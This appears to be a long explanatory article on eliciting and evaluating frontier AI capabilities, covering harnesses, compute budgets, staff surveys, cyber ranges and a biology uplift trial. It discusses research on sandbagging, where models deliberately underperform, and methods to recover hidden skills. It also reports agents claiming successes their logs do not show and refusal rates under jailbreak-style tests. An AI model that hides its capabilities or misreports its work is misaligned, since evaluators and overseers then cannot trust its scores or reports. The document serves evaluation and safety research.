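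On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness. That figure leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest harness also had somewhat different tools, and reasoning was off throughout, so a customer might see a smaller difference. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained more from planning than the other Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness.

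Even the interface used to access a model can affect its benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

### More attempts and more computation

The next method is to let the model try again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in each of two runs. Some of the six differed between runs, so the model solved eight different problems in total.

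AISI researchers measured the effects of extra attempts and extra computation more systematically. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They gave each run far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. These are the average gains in percentage points:

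| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in this study | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
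| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because resubmitting also uses tokens, so adding them would count some successes twice. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't.

The usual budgets on the two software tests are already large, so the small gains from raising them don't show that computation is unimportant for programming. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is tiny, yet all six models had stopped improving by the time they reached it.

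Small token budgets reduce models' performance most on long tasks. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates models' time horizons. Here, a model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person 2 hours. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is rough because the longest task in that set takes a person 12 hours.

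Newer models usually gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a tester who keeps last year's budget may underestimate this year's model by more than they underestimated last year's.

### Further training

Training a model further on examples of the task is usually the most expensive method, and people who use a model only through a chat product can't do it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this training can take surprisingly little data. When they trained models on a single correct demonstration, repeated many times, two models with no hidden skills each gained 10 percentage points on one of the tests.

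Training can also teach a model to do something it couldn't do before. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models then won nearly every game. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstration. The result shows that the models could memorise a few moves, but not that they were good at tic-tac-toe before training.

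### What successes and failures establish

The usual argument for taking elicitation seriously has three steps:

1. A verified success shows that the model has the capability under the conditions of that success.
2. A failure shows only that this attempt did not bring the capability out.
3. Failures therefore put an upper limit on a model's capability only in proportion to the effort behind them.

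The argument is sound, but its force depends on what counts as a verified success. For example, a user may supply the capability in the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by requiring a "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself provide the capability. Under this rule, a prompt may ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

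Many real hints are harder to classify. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model could produce complete new proofs when "guided by an expert". Such a proof shows what the expert and the model can do together. A hint like "check the smallest case" adds very little, but an expert who names the key lemma may have solved the hardest part. Running the task again without the hint would show how much the result depended on it.

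A harness can also contain hints. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses that helped weaker ones track who believes what, including when someone is being deceived. The weaker models improved greatly, but partly because the strong models had already worked out how to break the problem down.

Sometimes a model has already been trained on the answer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* concludes that all the models tested had been trained on at least some of that benchmark's problems and solutions. A memorized solution is useful to someone with exactly that problem, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve new ones.

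A model can also look an answer up. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The result shows that the model could solve the problem with web access, but not that it could have done all the mathematics itself.

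Luck matters most when there are few possible answers. A model guessing at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. McFadyen and colleagues considered a task within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two runs. Random guessing on a four-option question would pass a similar test, at least two successes in five tries, 37% of the time. The rule works much better for questions without answer options, and the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

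Scores also depend on who picks out the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model couldn't identify which one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. As with pass@k, the higher scores apply only to users who can recognise the right answer.

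Even an automatic check may be too lenient, as when code passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but maintainers would have rejected it. But METR doesn't treat those rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' capability, because the AI agents couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

Repeated failures become informative if there are enough of them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 made 100 more attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems it had never solved, and still solved none. If GPT-5 had a 3% chance of solving a particular problem, it would fail 100 times in a row only about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). So its success rate on any one of these problems, with that set-up, is probably below 3%. Another thousand failures would lower that limit further but wouldn't show what GPT-5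 could do with a different harness, so evaluators need to vary their methods as well as repeat them.

Greenblatt and colleagues accept that showing a model lacks a capability is hard, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found. But evaluators can decide beforehand which methods to try and what resources to use. If the model then fails, they can conclude that it probably can't do the task for someone with similar resources, which is often enough to act on.

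### Skills hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody can tell how much of its ability elicitation has missed. A model might even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To test elicitation methods against a known answer, researchers hide a skill in a model themselves and then see how much of it they can recover:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score)

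In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

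The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. It often recovered most of the skill in programming. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a very weak model and so hardly ever produced a correct solution for training to reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail when a skill is well hidden.

Taylor and colleagues made the test harder by not telling the testers which models had hidden skills. One team locked skills in two of five models, and another team tried to identify the two. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team judged only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

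Training on one correct demonstration did fully recover the hidden skills, although for one of the two models the researchers found this out only after the game. Training raised that model's score on a set of hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. By the formula above, the recovery was about 270%. Training had evidently done more than unlock hidden skills, and models without hidden skills also improved. A large gain from training is therefore good evidence of what a model can do afterwards, but weak evidence that its skills were hidden before.

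Training isn't always necessary. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden skills by changing a model's internal activity while it ran. They recorded this activity when the model was answering well and when it was underperforming, and used the average difference to define a direction, v. They then set the model's activity along that direction to its value when answering well, t, and left everything else unchanged. If h is the list of numbers that represents the activity, the change is

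h → h − (h·v)v + tv

The results depended on how the skill had been hidden:

| Models | Share of hidden skill recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven models locked with a password | 94–101% |
| Models from three families, trained by reinforcement to fail when they appeared to be under test | 95–101% |
| Two versions of Mistral-7B, locked by other researchers | 94% and 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, locked by the same researchers | 44% |
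| A model with an extra lock that disrupts its internal activity at every step | None |

An experiment by Le and colleagues shows why weak elicitation can be misleading. In one small model, the activity along v was −28 when the skill was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers gradually raised the activity between these values, accuracy stayed low until more than halfway, then rose sharply at around +31. Setting the activity to zero recovered only 26% of the skill, so an evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that the method hardly worked.

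In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues took a related approach with four larger models that they had instructed to answer wrongly. They switched off a small share of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. They chose the heads whose links with related heads had weakened most when the model was underperforming. This recovered more of the hidden skill than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and it lowered the models' normal accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

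Both methods need examples of the model answering well, which an evaluator may not have. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of good and bad answers, but for the password-locked models they used the password to get the good answers.

All these recovery rates are probably higher than evaluators could expect with an ordinary model. The researchers knew there was a skill to find, and a lock added by brief training may be easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

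### Learning from users' reports

Users collectively try far more prompts, tools and ways of working than any evaluator can, so their reports are a good source of ideas for elicitation. Reports of success are most useful when they include what the user did differently. Toumbourou, for example, mentions that the model built a bot to test the fighting game. Evaluators could give models a similar way to check their work on other tasks. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its work.

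METR had already tested models in Claude Code and Codex when the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that it didn't. A reply to the post points this out.

METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

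The users may still have been right about their own experience. People usually check on Claude Code and Codex while the tools work, whereas the models in METR's test worked alone. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. Programmers may therefore like these tools partly because the model is easy to correct, and a test without a person in it can't measure that.

Evaluators can test whether a user's trick works by running a model several times with the trick and several times without it, on tasks the user hasn't already solved.

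### How much elicitation is realistic

"The best performance feasible" depends on who is using the model, so no single result shows its "real" ability for every user. AISI notes that people differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. McFadyen and colleagues likewise argue that high-budget results are informative about well-funded users, and low-budget results about everyone else.

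Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about leaderboards after finding that the same harness can help one model and hinder another. To predict typical performance, they recommend testing all models in the harness people will actually use. To find the most a model can do, they recommend trying several harnesses and keeping the best result.

Extra effort stops being realistic when it depends on something the user won't have. Giving a model hundreds of tries and telling it after each one whether it was right is realistic when it is writing code that a computer can test, but not when it is advising someone about chest pain. Cost is a less permanent limit. A run of 50 million tokens may be too expensive for most people today, but as AISI points out, the price per token is falling, so ordinary users may later be able to get results that only a well-funded laboratory can get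 now.

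## What conflicting reports mean for dangerous-capability evaluations

Most users can ignore a result that only a well-funded laboratory can get from a model, unless that result is a successful attack on a hospital's computers. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or runaway AI research. Developers use these evaluations to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and what safeguards it needs. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that stop users from getting some of what a model can do.

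### Why evaluators need an upper limit

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to know the most that anyone could get a model to do. For example, under OpenAI's rules for cyberattacks, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" this level. The company acted on that possibility without having shown that the model had reached the level.

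Ruling out a capability takes many failed attempts. GPT-5 failed a FrontierMath problem 100 times, which showed only that its success rate on that problem was probably below 3%. To show that a method works less than once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 failures, and the result applies only to the method tested. Even a rate that low may be too high, because if 5,000 people each tried a method that works once in 1,000 tries, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded.

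Anecdotes can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody counts the failures and few of the people reporting them were trying to get the most out of the model.

### "Users have not managed it, so the model cannot do it"

Professional evaluators sometimes treat a lack of public reports as evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because there were no public reports of the model automating any key field.

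A lack of public reports that a model can do something is stronger evidence that it can't if a success would probably have become public. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do something. If it can, and there was a 90% chance that someone would have publicly reported it by now, the lack of a report lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 9%. If the chance of a report was only 5%, the estimate falls to about 49%.

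METR's use of the argument was reasonable because many skilled people would like to automate a field of research, and many of them would boast if they succeeded, although a company might prefer to keep quiet. The argument is much weaker for weapons and crime, where few people try, those who try may lack the skill to get good results, and anyone who succeeds has a strong reason to hide it.

Users may also have failed because a safeguard stopped them.

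### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released together in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Fable refuses a hobbyist's request to find weaknesses in a program, while Mythos gives a security company a full list, the two users' reports will look like evidence about two models of very different ability.

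Anthropic first released such a pair in June. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as identical except that Fable limits what users can do. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had decided less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Yet Anthropic said Fable 5 was more capable than anything it had previously released.

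Safeguards can differ even between two accounts for the same product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Safeguards can also block harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to an update of Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked. A biology student whose request was blocked before the update might easily have concluded that the model was bad at biology.

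Stronger safeguards can even make the more capable model look like the weaker one. On a set of tests that try to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. What an outsider sees is roughly

chance of success = chance that the model complies × chance that it succeeds if it complies

Suppose Astra would succeed at some forbidden task 90% of the time if it complied, and Sol only 30%. Someone using these tricks would succeed with Astra 0.085 × 0.9 = 7.7% of the time and with Sol 0.41 × 0.3 = 12.3% of the time, so reports from such users would make Sol look more capable at the task than Astra.

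Evaluators therefore often test a model with its safeguards off. This shows what the model could help someone do if they got past the safeguards or stole it. Whether a product is safe to sell also depends on how well its safeguards work, which needs a separate test. A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would get through is 59%. In practice, similar requests probably tend to be refused together, and OpenAI also says it has improved how its safeguards handle context from earlier conversations.

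### Biology: what a model knows and what a novice can do with it

AI models have appeared to match expert biologists on written tests for some time. In 2025, Götting and colleagues reported that expert virologists scored about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. It might seem, then, that a novice using the model could do what an expert does.

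*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included o3. Their safety filters were switched off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the results.

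The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, though the second comes close. The difference in the third row is significant, but people who kept attending may not be typical of everyone who started.

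Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so it could have missed a large effect, and "no significant difference" doesn't mean that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so people with AI could have been about a quarter as likely to finish as the others, or more than two and a half times as likely.

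Other measures in the same trial suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

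Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and most uplift trials in this field have used written work. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that on a written exercise in planning to acquire a biological weapon, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Participants in the laboratory trial could also use Opus 4. Hong and colleagues note that the earlier hands-on laboratory trials had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

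These results are compatible because each kind of test measures something different. In a test made of expert questions, a specialist has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details, so the score measures what the model knows. A novice has to notice that the cells look wrong, describe them to the model, judge whether the answer makes sense and then carry it out by hand. A written planning exercise doesn't test the physical work.

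The trial's records suggest which parts of the work the models helped with. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for a DNA assembly task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The models were therefore responsible for some of the failure. Users may have contributed too, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture, although people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture.

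Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now old, novices may get better at using them, and special software could give more help than a plain chat. But the trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn ordinary novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it provides very little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

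### Cyber: a network that AISI expected to hold

Evaluators can test cyberattacks much more directly, because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer. They build a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest range the institute has made. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, the network had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

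| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate under these conditions above 78% with 95% confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it leaves out runs that didn't finish. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

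The test conditions matter as much as the scores. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release with its cyber safeguards off, and says the results don't reflect what the public can do with the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team watching and that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start.

Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for finding out what the model can do, but the other two conditions made the task easier. A real company's staff might notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took. Until AISI repeats the test without the mistake, nobody can say how many of the runs would still have succeeded. The result shows that the model can break into a hardened but undefended network when it starts with some extra access, which is a much weaker finding than that it could break into any well-run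 company.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, had reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because Irregular's targets may have been stronger than AISI's network, AISI's mistake may have made the difference, or the budgets or the software around the model may have differed. Experts can therefore disagree over a word like "hardened" much as users disagree over "it works".

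GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is just as easy to over-interpret, since AISI's result alone does not show that the older model posed little danger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, and that some of these flaws could have had a serious effect on security. Irregular reported them all to the people responsible for the products. Finding a flaw is a different task from taking over a whole network, which Sol failed to do on AISI's range.

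### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

An earlier argument, over Claude Mythos Preview, depended on how much help a test gives the model. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, said it could find serious flaws that people had overlooked in widely used software, and restricted access to a small group of organisations. AISLE, a security company, replied that small open models could find many of the flaws Anthropic had chosen as examples. If so, the restrictions would achieve little, since anyone can download an open model.

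AISLE's test, however, gave the small models the relevant code already isolated from the rest of the program. That removed the search, which is a large part of the work. A model shown only flawed code can also score well by calling everything flawed.

Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, five of which contain a serious flaw. A small model flags 90% of the flawed pieces, but also 10% of the sound ones. If testers show it only the five flawed pieces, it finds four or five of them. If they show it the whole program, it finds the same four or five but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is real. The model's ability is the same in both tests, but only the first result makes it look like a match for Mythos.

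Hints can raise a model's success rate substantially even when they reveal less than the location of the flaw. In Liu, Dai and colleagues' *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI models, concrete hints raised the best model's success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on one measure and from 31.7% to 46.3% on another.

The small models' results show that recognising such a flaw doesn't require a frontier model once somebody has pointed to the right code. This matters for setting an upper limit on danger, because skilled people could do the searching themselves or write software to help, though they would still need an efficient way to discard false alarms. AISLE's test therefore gives good reason to think that restricting one model leaves some of the risk in place, but it doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws unaided.

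Tests of complete attacks make the gap look larger. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an AISI range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial equipment, but AISI warned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking such equipment.

A separate AISI study found that open models lag behind the best closed ones in cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured in 2025. AISI said it couldn't predict from this whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, restricting a closed model mainly gives defenders time to fix flaws, because people who download an open model can usually remove its safeguards.

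### Staff surveys and the speed of AI research

Developers also test whether their models could greatly speed up AI research, which might bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. For this risk, developers use informal reports directly in formal decisions. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results, may include a survey in which the company's own staff say how much the model helps them, or whether it could replace a colleague.

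Such a survey collects anecdotes from a known number of respondents and avoids some of the selection in public posts, but the respondents can still be wrong about their own gains, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were. In a forum post, wunan doubts the figures in a system card for this reason. Heavy users had reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The higher mean also suggests that a few people gave very high answers. For example, if five people report gains of 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 2x and 8x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.1x.

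In its review of the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, METR concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when the sample is small. If a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher and all say no, as many as 18% of all its employees might still say yes.

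METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation. A model that can't replace any researcher could still speed up all of them, and asking about replacement wouldn't reveal that. METR notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which outsiders therefore couldn't check.

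Companies and outsiders then gave different estimates of AI's effect on research. Kwa estimated a productivity gain above 2x from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced, but notes that the Mythos system card put the effect on the company's research and development as a whole "well short of" 2x. Kwa considers the two compatible because progress also depends on things like computing power, so making researchers more than twice as productive need not double the speed of progress.

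In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

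METR published its own assessment in November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

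The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. That range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a decision that depended on the difference would be close to arbitrary. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where models are strongest.

Summaries can easily leave out the qualification about well-defined tasks. AP (2026), for example, opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim covers all of the company's development work, including the kinds that METR found hardest to measure.

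METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. That was METR's main conclusion about risk, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Safety margins and reporting rules

A company sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger, so that it has time to respond after a model crosses it. This safety margin has to allow for measurement errors, capabilities that testers failed to elicit, and progress before the next test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardened network only seven months after it reported on the first model to break into its small, weakly defended one.

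Treating "we cannot rule it out" as a reason to act, as OpenAI did with Astra, adds another margin of safety. So does testing with the safeguards off, or with larger budgets than most users could afford. These practices can make a model look more dangerous than the product people can buy, but evaluators accept that because underestimating the danger could do more harm. Some of the burden falls on legitimate users, such as biologists whose harmless questions a filter blocks and security teams that can't get access to a stronger model.

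A margin also shouldn't hide what the test found. If an evaluator adds hints, a large budget and a head start and then reports only "the model broke in", readers can't tell how much each contributed. The reports on AISI's test are useful because they state the number of runs, the cost, the lack of defenders and the set-up mistake, and because an older model failed on the same network. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial, so they couldn't later present the more favourable cell-culture result as the main one. For staff surveys, METR recommended larger samples, finer answer options and better framing, together with other evidence that might give earlier warning.

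Rules about redaction matter too, because the best evidence is often confidential. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence. But METR was free to disclose that this had happened, say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see which conclusions they are taking on trust.

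## How much weight an informal report deserves

Few posts about AI come with a table of the evidence behind them, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, so readers have to work out for themselves how far a post should change their minds. Probability theory has a rule for this. It compares how likely the report would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

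Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the report was equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and readers should ignore it however vivid it is.

### Two failures and a success

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can draw up a month's rota for a hospital ward without breaking any staffing rules. A nurse types one hurried sentence, gets a rota that breaks several, and posts about it. With such a hurried prompt, a capable model might fail 70% of the time and an incapable one 98%, succeeding otherwise only through luck or help that the user doesn't mention. The failure is therefore 0.98 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4 times as likely if the model is incapable, so the reader's belief that it is capable should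 fall only from 50% to 42%.

Suppose a tester spends a week on better prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and still gets no valid rota. A capable model would fail that test perhaps 10% of the time, so the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.1 = 9.8 and the reader's belief should fall to 9%. About seven failures from careless tests would have the same effect, but only if they were independent. If all seven nurses used the same free model without tools, their failures together would count for little more than one.

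A success after a careless try has a probability of 0.3 if the model is capable and 0.02 if it isn't, a ratio of 15. This assumes the nurse posts the rota, so anyone can check it against the rules. If the nurse writes only that the rota was perfect, readers have to allow for the nurse having missed an error. Suppose users accept a faulty rota 20% of the time. The post has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 if the model is capable and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216 if it isn't, so the ratio drops to about 2.

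| Report | Probability if capable | Probability if not | Ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, careless try | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.4 against | 42% |
| Failure, thorough elicitation | 0.10 | 0.98 | 9.8 against | 9% |
| Success, nobody else can check | 0.44 | 0.216 | 2 for | 67% |
| Success, anyone can check | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 for | 94% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for real posts. But the ratio in the first row would stay low even if its probabilities were far off. If a capable model failed only 30% of careless tries, the ratio would still be just 3.3.

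Two people can also apply the rule correctly to the same post and still disagree. After seeing the checked rota, a sceptic who started at 10% should move to 63%, and an enthusiast who started at 90% should move to 99%.

### What to look for

A result that others can check deserves the most weight, provided the check tests the right thing. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that translated database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL accepted much of the code, but about 78% of those acceptances did not show that the code was correct, because PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the things it refers to exist. An empty translation scored better than the agent on every headline measure the team had published. When the team compared the results with a real Oracle database, 108 of 216 pieces of code were demonstrably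 correct. The team now judges the code by verified outcomes and treats another model's opinion only as advice.

A full transcript shows what the user contributed and what the model did. Grynets and colleagues count cases in which an agent reports success at a task, such as sending an email, but the log shows no such action. If a transcript ruled out most luck and hidden help in the rota example, the chance of a false success might fall from 2% to 0.1%, and the ratio would rise from 15 to 300.

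Readers can use the version and settings to judge whether a report applies to them. In one project, the same change to the instructions improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points on one installation, lowered it by 3.4 on a second and had no effect on a third. Someone using the first installation could honestly recommend the change to someone using the second, where it would make sorting worse.

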